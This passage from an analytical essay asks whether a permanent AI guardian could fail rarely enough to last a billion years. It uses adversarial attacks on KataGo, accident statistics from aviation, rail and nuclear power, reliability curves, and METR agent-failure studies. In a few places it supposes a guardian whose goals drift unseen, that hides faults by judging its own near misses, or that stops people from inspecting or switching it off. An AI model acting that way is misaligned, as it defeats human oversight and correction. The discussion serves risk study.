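Software flaws are mostly mistakes by programmers, but a guardian's judgement could also have weaknesses that nobody wrote and no one can find by reading the code. In 2022, for example, researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by making KataGo blunder, although it played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it easily.

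The same approach worked against superhuman programs other than KataGo, and people could learn it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without help from a computer.

In 2024, Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested three ways to defend Go programs against a known weakness: extra training on positions that exposed it, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly by exploiting variations of the original weakness.

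A guardian's ordinary performance would reveal worryingly little about how well it could withstand deliberate attacks. KataGo can beat every human champion and still lose to a program that plays like a beginner but exploits its weaknesses. Go was also a favorable case for the defenders, because its rules are simple and fixed and they knew what kind of attack to expect.

However, the attackers could practise against an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked, with no penalty for losing. A guardian could deny its rivals this advantage. A rival that had to attack without practice, and faced arrest if it failed, would be much less likely to succeed. But programs that the attackers had not trained against shared KataGo's weakness, so a rival might be able to practise on a similar AI of its own.

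### When a hard problem gets easier

Copies of a guardian in different star systems would need to verify that messages from one another were genuine. An opponent who could forge a message might send every copy the same fatal update. Computers today check messages with digital signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer solve the problems behind most of the digital signatures now in use. Governments are therefore moving to systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers chose lattice problems because they expected these problems to be hard even for quantum computers.

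A new idea could weaken lattice-based cryptography in the same way. Suppose someone found a quantum method that solved lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, but one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs only 2¹⁰⁰.

Defenders could switch to a different problem, but only once they knew about the method. An attacker who found it first could keep it secret until the attack.

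Only the attacker's knowledge would have changed, not the lattices. A guardian that relied on such a problem could go ten thousand years without a failure and still get no warning before the risk jumped.

### If there is nothing left to invent

Such jumps may eventually end. Finnveden and colleagues use Bostrom's term "technological maturity" for the point at which a civilisation has invented every technology that could cause a large shift in power. They argue that after this point, new inventions could no longer upset a society's values. By the same reasoning, no rival could surprise a guardian that had reached this point with a new kind of weapon.

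The attacks on KataGo and Shor's method suggest that a civilisation could have every machine that physics allows and still be surprised by new ways to attack one. Finding the weakness in KataGo took no new technology, only a better search among moves that had always been legal. Shor's method was a discovery in mathematics, which has no known end.

A guardian could rely less on unsolved problems. If two copies share a long list of random numbers before they separate, they can check each other's messages with methods that no amount of computing can defeat. They can make the chance of a forgery as small as they like, but they have to keep the list secret and will eventually use it up. Proofs that software meets its specification can give similar protection, to the extent that their assumptions about the hardware and the outside world hold.

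Maturity would also stop the guardian from improving its technology. If neither side can invent anything better, the guardian's lead stops growing and each attack keeps the same chance of success. The hazard rate then stays constant unless the guardian keeps adding resources, finds the remaining flaws before its rivals do, or makes attacks rarer. A mature guardian that faced just one serious attack per century would need to hold each attack's chance of success to about one in 100 million to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years.

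## How fast accident rates fell in aviation, nuclear power and railways

Decades of accident records from airlines, railways and nuclear power plants show how fast engineers have cut the failure rates of real machines, and whether the improvement slowed.

### Airlines

In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight dies in an accident or deliberate attack. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide results.

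| Period | Death risk per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1-fold |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7-fold |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1-fold |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9-fold |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7-fold |

The risk fell 39-fold in about half a century, or roughly 7% a year. Barnett said the risk has kept halving every decade, though people might expect it to reach a level below which it could not fall.

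If a guardian's failure rate halved every decade forever, its risks would add up to a finite total. The rate would fall about a thousandfold per century, so 99.9% of the total risk would come in the first century. A guardian that started at 1% per century would need about 200 years, or 20 halvings, to reach one in 100 million per century, the constant rate that gives a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. Airlines have halved their accident rate just over five times.

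The decline is less clear in the newest figures. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, against one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. At that pace the rate halves about every 13 years. IATA also calculates a fatality risk, which gives more weight to accidents that kill a larger share of the people on board. In its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average of this risk falls from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and is still 0.12 in 2025.

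According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025 caused 260 of the 387 deaths. The death rate for 2025 was 78 per billion passengers, or one in 12.8 million, slightly worse than Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–2022.

Fatal accidents are so few that chance has a large effect on each year's figures. A count of four is consistent with a true average from 1.1 to 10.2, so even the fall from ten accidents to four could be due to chance. It may take another decade to tell whether the halving has continued.

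The risk of death halves every decade per boarding, so if the number of boardings doubled every decade, the number of deaths per year would not fall. Learmount estimates in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* that the number of flights has roughly tripled since 1980, or grown about 2.5% a year. If traffic keeps growing at that pace and IATA's rate per flight keeps falling by about 5% a year, the expected number of fatal accidents per year halves every 25 years instead of every 13. Similarly, if a guardian makes more decisions every century, its total risk per century falls only if it cuts the risk per decision faster than the number of decisions grows.

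The risk also varies widely between countries. In 2018–2022 the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times the risk in the safest group. In the United States the risk fell by 98% between 1994–1996 and 2007–2015, to one in 127 million, according to NEXTOR (2019), a group of university centres for aviation research. But in January 2025 a passenger jet collided with a helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet.

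### Railways

Andrew Evans of Imperial College London has published a series of studies of fatal train collisions and derailments in Europe. PACTS, a British transport safety group, summarises the edition covering 1980 to 2019. From 1990 the number of these accidents per train-kilometre fell by 5.6% a year (95% range 4.2% to 7.1%), which halves the rate about every 12 years. Evans estimated the 2019 rate at 0.85 accidents per billion train-kilometres.

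The rate of fatal train accidents in Europe has fallen at a fairly steady pace. The first edition of Evans's *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* gave a decline of 6.3% a year for 1990–2009, and Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, gives 5.4% for 1990–2017. In Great Britain the long-term decline was 7.4% a year, and the country had no fatal collision or derailment in the twelve years to 2019. In 2020 a derailment at Carmont in Scotland killed three people. In 2024 two passenger trains collided head-on at Talerddig in Wales and one passenger died, according to the British rail investigators' *Annual Report for 2025*.

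Other measures of railway safety have improved more slowly. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) reports 32.4% fewer significant accidents of all kinds in 2024 than in 2010, a decline of about 2.8% a year. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Annual overviews on Safety and Interoperability in SERA (2021)* (2022) describes collisions, derailments and train fires as "stagnating" during the 2010s, although its figures include non-fatal accidents as well as the fatal ones Evans studied.

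Almost two thirds of the people who died in EU railway accidents in 2024 were on the tracks without permission, and another quarter died at level crossings. Evans found that severe level-crossing accidents had fallen only slowly since 1990. Railways seem to have improved most where they control the equipment, and less where the danger involves people outside the railway. A guardian might likewise reduce its own faults more easily than threats from others.

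### Nuclear power

A core-damage accident, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, is a closer parallel to guardian failure because it usually destroys the reactor permanently. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four at power reactors up to the end of 2011, treating the three reactors at Fukushima as one accident. By then the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,766 years, or one accident per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% range of 1,442 to 13,548. In 1975, an official American study had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years.

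The accident rate for nuclear power depends on which accidents are counted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, but many happened early on or at experimental reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry publication, lists three significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years, or about one per 6,200.

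Core melts alone are too rare to show a trend. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) therefore collected 174 nuclear accidents of all sizes and estimated the cost of each. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million dropped significantly after Chernobyl in 1986 and has since been roughly flat, at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, typical nuclear accidents became less costly, but extreme losses became more common. Among accidents above $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Since 1980, accidents above a given cost have been only about 3.5 times as common as accidents above ten times that cost. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in the database. Wheatley and colleagues note that safety improvements in complex systems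 often reduce small failures but make extreme ones more frequent or larger. If that is true of guardians, a fall in minor faults could lead people to believe wrongly that a fatal failure has become less likely.

Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of learning in two lists of nuclear accidents. They found no clear improvement in the smaller list, which came from a newspaper. In the larger one, compiled by Sovacool, the yearly chance of an accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. This was only a 2.5-fold drop, during a period when the industry's total operating experience grew more than 150-fold.

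Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, reached a much more favourable result from near misses, although two of them had also worked on the 2015 study. They added up the estimated chance that each near miss would have led to core damage, then divided the total by the years of operation. Ten near misses with a 1% chance each would count as a tenth of an accident. By this measure, the American core-damage rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000.

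The two studies can both be right, since one measures costly accidents worldwide and the other mainly measures near misses at American plants. The near-miss method draws on far more events, but it depends on risk models for its probabilities. The 2018 paper reports that the regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010. It also warns that the method may not fully capture rare accidents beyond what the plants were designed for, and Fukushima was one of those.

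Even the most favourable figure, 1 in 100,000 per year (0.1% per century), is 100,000 times too high for a guardian meant to last a billion years.

### Reliability growth curves

Engineers who test a new machine, fix what breaks and test it again usually see failures become rarer. In 1964 J. T. Duane found that when he divided the total number of failures so far by the total operating time, and plotted the result against operating time on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line. His data came from aircraft generators, a jet engine and hydro-mechanical devices, according to SaRS, a society of safety and reliability engineers.

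A straight line on such a graph is a power law. If n(t) is the number of failures by operating time t, then

n(t)/t = k × t^(−α), so n(t) = k × t^(1 − α),

where k is a constant and α is the steepness of the line. The failure rate at time t is the slope of n(t), which is (1 − α) × k × t^(−α). In 1972 Larry Crow of the US Army turned Duane's line into a statistical model in which failures happen at random and the formula gives their expected number. Engineers can use his version to test whether an apparent improvement might be chance.

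NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards institute's handbook, puts α between 0.3 and 0.6 in typical industrial tests. In one example, a system failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test, first after 33 hours and last after 1,499. The fitted α was 0.437, and the average time between failures had risen to an estimated 333 hours by the end of the test.

Because α is below 1, t^(1 − α) grows without limit, and so does the expected number of failures. Suppose α is 0.5 and a machine fails ten times in its first 1,000 hours.

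| Operating hours so far | Expected failures so far | Failures per 1,000 hours at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.005 |

Whenever operating time grows a hundredfold, the failure rate falls tenfold and the total number of failures grows tenfold. A guardian that started at a 1% risk per century and improved at this pace would almost certainly fail within a billion years.

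The curve bends this way because rare faults take longer to find. A fault that occurs once in a million hours will usually go unnoticed for about a million hours. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a simpler pattern, with a brief group of early failures followed by a constant failure rate. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, also from NASA, fits Duane's model to a well-known set of 56 failures and gets an α of 0.283, but warns that improvement usually stops at some point. If a guardian's failure rate levelled off like this, eventual failure would be certain.

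### Decline per year and decline per hour of experience

The airline and railway figures track the decline in accident rates by year, while Duane's curve tracks the decline in failure rates as operating hours accumulate. In a growing industry, both can show an exponential decline over time. Suppose an industry's annual and cumulative operating hours both double every decade. With an α of 0.5, its failure rate per hour falls by 29% each decade, but its failures per year rise by 41% because it operates twice as many hours.

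Aviation risk fell much faster than an α of 0.6 would predict. At that α, the world's total flying experience would have to have grown about 450-fold since the early 1970s to explain the 39-fold fall in risk. It grew far less, so something besides the slow discovery of faults in existing aircraft must also have made flying safer. Nuclear power did worse, with risk falling 2.5-fold while experience grew 150-fold, which corresponds to an α of about 0.18.

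Rose and Sweeting's model has the accident rate falling exponentially with experience in recent decades, rather than by a power law. If that continued, the world's reactors would have only about 75 more accidents after 2010, counting minor ones, however long people used nuclear power. Under a power law with an α of 0.18, the number would grow without limit. For the first 14,700 reactor-years after 2010, or about 33 years with 450 reactors, the exponential predicts 41 accidents and the power law 55. Even after those 33 years it would be hard to tell which was right, and of the two curves only the exponential allows a machine to last forever.

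A single guardian gains one century of experience per century, so on a growth curve its failure rate falls only as a power of time. It could learn faster by running more copies. But if any one copy could cause guardian failure and α is below 1, the extra copies would add more risk than the extra experience would remove.

### What brought the rates down

Much of the improvement began with investigating accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette list several examples from nuclear power. After a reactor in Idaho went out of control in the 1950s, designers had to make sure that a rise in power would dampen the nuclear reaction. The 1957 Windscale accident in England helped establish the use of several barriers against the release of radioactivity. After Three Mile Island, plants got full simulators of their own control rooms and new emergency instructions. Because of Fukushima, designers are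 moving towards reactors that can stay cool for long periods without mains power.

New equipment also helped. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that trains passing red signals caused 40% of the accidents Evans studied in the 1990s but 21% in the 2010s. Evans credits this fall to systems that stop trains automatically. But PACTS's summary of the earlier analysis describes the mix of causes as unchanged, so the size of this effect is uncertain. For airlines, Barnett points to collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of American regulators and accident investigators.

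Redundancy matters most when something has already gone wrong. The tsunami that destroyed three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded a neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, which helped its operators keep the reactors under control.

The effect of regulation is harder to measure. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, but the audited airlines also fly more jets and fewer small propeller planes. *Airline Safety*, an earlier study of American carriers, found that airlines founded after deregulation had twelve times the death risk of established ones in 1979–1986. Their arrival cut the improvement in domestic jet safety at the time by nearly half.

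Industries do not learn from accidents automatically. IATA found that only 63% of accident investigations from 2019 to 2023 produced a report as international rules require, and in Africa only 19% did. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes "we don't build our reactors that way" as a common reaction to a nuclear accident abroad.

A guardian could replace its equipment and add redundancy more thoroughly than any airline. Regulation would be harder to copy, because a regulator has to be able to overrule the company it inspects, and the guardian, as a singleton, by definition has nobody above it.

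### Failures that nobody survives

When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage, and what they learn makes thousands of other aircraft safer. Eubanks contrasts the many airlines with the single guardian. If the guardian fails, there may be no investigators, and no guardian will be left to improve.

A guardian's failure rate can therefore fall steeply while its risk of fatal failure stays the same. Suppose that a guardian begins with 1,000 minor faults, each with a 10% chance per century of causing a failure, and repairs each one after it does. It also has one fatal fault, with a 0.01% chance per century. The guardian has about 100 minor failures in its first century, but after 10,000 years it averages fewer than one every 30,000 years. The risk from the fatal fault has not changed over that period, because the guardian only discovers a fault when it causes a failure. That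 fault alone gives the guardian less than an even chance of lasting a million years.

Near misses are the best substitute for fatal accidents as a source of lessons. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, argue that the nuclear industry must study minor incidents and near-accidents as well as disasters. Between 1990 and 1992, the American nuclear regulator received more than 6,600 reports of plants not operating as designed, including 107 about significant events. A guardian could monitor itself far more closely than that and learn from every fault that its other safeguards stopped.

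Estimating the remaining risk would be harder. If a guardian had a thousand near misses per century, keeping the total risk for the century to one in 100 million would require each near miss to have at most a one in 100 billion chance of becoming fatal. Nobody can count events that rare, so engineers would have to multiply the chances that each remaining safeguard fails. The result would be far too low if the safeguards shared a weakness.

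Some fatal failures might also give no warning. A slow change in a guardian's goals would not trip any safeguard if the guardian itself decided what counted as a near miss. Outside observers or stored older copies of the guardian might notice the change, as long as the guardian still let them inspect it.

Simulation would let a guardian learn from failures without causing real accidents. It could put a copy of itself in a simulated emergency, let the copy fail, and then correct the fault in itself and every other copy. This would give it some of the advantage that airlines get from having many aircraft. But a simulation contains only the dangers that its designers thought to include or that it happens to generate. Experts can leave out a lot, as shown by the near misses that were absent from the American regulator's models.

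### The Boeing 737 MAX

A change to a safe design can undo decades of improvement. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of an airliner that had flown since the 1960s. Its new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although each plane had two, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

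In October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. American regulators then estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months after the first crash, the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, which did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020.

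The MAX had made roughly half a million flights, so its fatal accident rate was about four per million, more than ten times the world average. Flying was still getting safer worldwide, with IATA's five-year average fatality risk falling from 0.18 per million flights in 2017 to 0.12 in 2019. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*, Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–2022 is 42% lower than the figure for the decade before, even though it includes both crashes. The crashes had little effect on the average because the MAX was a small part of a large and varied fleet.

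Unlike an aircraft model, a guardian has no alternatives in service alongside it. If it installs a flawed update in all its copies, its failure rate becomes the new version's, however good its earlier record. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines had other planes to fly. People could switch off a faulty guardian only if they noticed the fault in time, the guardian let them, and they could survive without its protection during the repairs.

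## Whether AI systems fail less often the longer they run

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems fail as their tasks get longer. If AI systems that get through the early part of a task become less likely to fail later, a guardian's failure rate might also fall with age.

Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled professionals on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which use tools and take many steps without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, since an agent that succeeds usually takes much less time than a person.

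### A constant chance of failure per minute

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked for the simplest curve that would explain METR's results on 170 tasks. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

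Under this model, the horizon for 80% success should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the horizon for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system METR had tested, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise in the data. He judged that his curve, which has one parameter, fitted about as well overall as METR's, which has two, but he left a formal statistical comparison to others.

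People succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant failure rate would give 6.25% success at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4% and the gap is larger than he thought.

### A falling chance of failure

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task. The chance of getting through a task of length t, and the hazard rate at that point, are

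S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k) and h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1).

Here λ sets the timescale, and the shape parameter k sets how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and were about 0.37 for people. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the most advanced models as 0.6 to 0.9. Ord changed his mind because the estimates for every model were on the same side of 1, and he now thinks that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

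On tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a 0.1% success rate, while a k of 0.6 gives 6% and a k of 0.37 gives 20%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the constant hazard gives the highest success rate, at 93%, compared with 84% for a k of 0.6 and 74% for a k of 0.37.

METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull. The two nearly agree in the middle of the data but differ greatly at the extremes. The horizon for 99% success is one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he says the data cannot settle the choice.

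Under both curves, a guardian's chance of survival goes to zero over time. The Weibull's cumulative hazard is (t/λ)^k, which grows without limit for any k above zero. If k is 0.6, a tenfold increase in t cuts the hazard rate 2.5-fold but raises the cumulative hazard fourfold. Duane's growth curve for machines under test has the same form, with 1 − α in place of k. Under METR's curve, the hazard rate eventually falls as 1/t, which is just slow enough for the cumulative hazard to grow without limit.

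The table applies the Weibull curve to guardians that each have a 1% chance of failing in their first century.

| Shape k | Age at which survival falls to 50% | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 6,900 years | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically 0 |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 116,000 years | 8% | 7 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.37 (people) | 9.3 million years | 74% | 2% |

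A falling hazard rate greatly improves a guardian's chance of lasting a million years. But the guardian would still have little chance of lasting a billion, even if its hazard rate fell as fast as the one Hamilton found for people, which falls faster than any AI model's.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The hazard may not really fall during a task. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and Ord noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant hazard appear to fall.

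Suppose that an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on half of all tasks and 1 per hour on the other half. It completes 64% of one-hour tasks, 31% of five-hour tasks and 18% of ten-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, 64% success on one-hour tasks would imply only 10% on five-hour tasks and 1% on ten-hour tasks. The agent does better than that because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the half with the lower failure rate. Similarly, a guardian whose failure rate nobody knows seems to get safer with age, because the longer it runs without failing, the more likely it is that its rate is low.

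METR's tasks vary greatly in difficulty. METR usually runs each task six times. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had been a coin flip, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of tasks.

Zhao proved that mixtures of tasks with constant hazards can produce both Weibull curves with k below 1 and METR's curve when its slope is 1 or less. Tasks with rising hazards can produce them too. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53, close to Hamilton's value for AI models. Hamilton's result is therefore weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

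Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Someone reading a curve that counts every minute equally can therefore mistake a feature of the tasks for a change in the agent.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard falls during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at tasks twice as long. If the hazard falls with k = 0.6, it equals the chance that one run succeeds at tasks about 3.2 times as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls. In the main analysis of the newer data, results for nine of the ten leading models pointed to a rising hazard, but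 when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, the results were unclear for all ten.

This test assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous answer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there. When the same steps began a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573. The assumption failed mainly because the longer task made the model look up numbers in longer lists.

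In the 48-step runs, the model was more likely to make an error in the second half than in the first, at least on some problems. The share of runs that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than if the risk had been equal in both halves. When Zhao started the model afresh at step 25 with the correct intermediate answer, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This supports returning a guardian to a tested state, provided something can verify the state it restarts from.

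Other step-by-step studies have reported different results. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks and found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises. But the averages seem to include runs that had already gone wrong, and agents rarely recovered from a first error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. A constant failure rate per step fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

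*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant failure rate predicts 33%. But the average over all ten models in the study fell less than a constant rate predicts, from 76% to 51%.

### Progress from one model to the next

New models fail much less often than old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour and the doubling time was seven months.

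If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the hazard rate falls exponentially, which would easily satisfy the condition for surviving forever. The web version of Ord's essay, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), claims that if the horizons for every success rate double together, the hazard must halve at every point in a task. This is exactly right only if the hazard is constant throughout the task. If k is 0.6, each doubling cuts the hazard by about a third, but the decline is still exponential.

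If the trend continued, a model would reach a 50% horizon of a billion years in 2038, after only 38 more doublings. But METR's record covers only models released since 2019, and the doubling time has roughly halved in less than two years, so nobody can assume that the present pace will last even a decade. The money, computing power and research behind the trend also cannot keep growing exponentially for millions of years.

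The trend is also a comparison between different models. According to Ord, the improvement came from λ, while k hardly changed, so newer models start with a lower hazard, but it doesn't fall more steeply during a task. A guardian could follow the trend only by repeatedly replacing itself with a better model, and each replacement could go fatally wrong.

AI systems could also already have a minimum failure rate that doesn't affect the trend. Suppose every model has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of some rare failure that progress never removes. At a 27-hour horizon, ordinary mistakes are about 26,000 times more common, so no one would notice the rare failure. Horizons would keep doubling for about four more years before it began to dominate. Yet even a guardian that made no ordinary mistakes would have a 58% chance of failing this way in any given century.

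The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different treatments of the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that errors in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons seem to be much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. For 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

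Models also do worse when a computer cannot check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A guardian would often have to make decisions that nobody could check in advance.

### A million steps without an error

Builders can also make a long task safer by splitting it up and checking every piece. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone usually fail with more than five or six disks.

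Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap language model. The copy received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting positions. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed that answer to the next copy. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs of faulty reasoning. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

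Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that all the wrong answers agree, and that the winner needs a lead of d votes. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

If each answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, roughly what the researchers saw, a system using a single copy per move would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of finishing. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate per move to one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing to 99.9%.

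The required lead in votes grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for s steps is proportional to s × ln s. If each copy has to plan several moves at once, the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves, because long answers rarely match exactly. At the same error rate per answer, a system that took one step every second and required a lead of six votes would have a 97% chance of running for a billion years without an error. But with a fixed lead, the risk of an error at each step stays constant, so a system meant to last forever would have to keep raising the lead.

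The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each step has one correct move under the strategy the researchers supplied. The disks' positions contain all the information a copy needs, and the moves are all about equally hard. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the correct moves.

Even so, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had usually given the same wrong answer on even one move, the vote would probably have chosen it. A guardian deciding how to respond to a new weapon would have no list of correct moves, and its copies could share a mistaken strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and the puzzle tested only the first. They also had agents decide how to split up large multiplication problems, but describe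 those experiments as preliminary.

### Failed tasks and failed guardians

When an agent fails one of METR's tasks, METR records the result and starts another run. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its 27-hour tasks. A guardian that made as many mistakes might still last for centuries if it caught and repaired them. Nobody has measured what fraction of an AI's mistakes would be irreparable, so the failure rates in these studies cannot be converted into a guardian's failure rate per century.

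Much of a guardian's work might consist of separate incidents, such as stopping one conspiracy and then another. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Even if the hazard falls during each task, it returns to its initial level when the next one begins, so the guardian's total risk grows with the number of incidents unless it learns from them.

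For a permanent guardian, keeping its goals intact would be a single task that never ended. The best public models have a time horizon of about a day, and a century is more than 30,000 times longer. These experiments also measure whether an agent can do what someone asks, but an AI whose goals had changed might keep completing every task it was given until it had a reason to stop.

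## Whether anyone could know that the failure rate is low enough

A guardian could work without a failure for a million years and still be almost certain to fail within a billion. Before people relied on it permanently, they would need some reason to think its true failure rate was low enough. A long record without failures is much weaker evidence of this than one might expect.

### What a clean record supports

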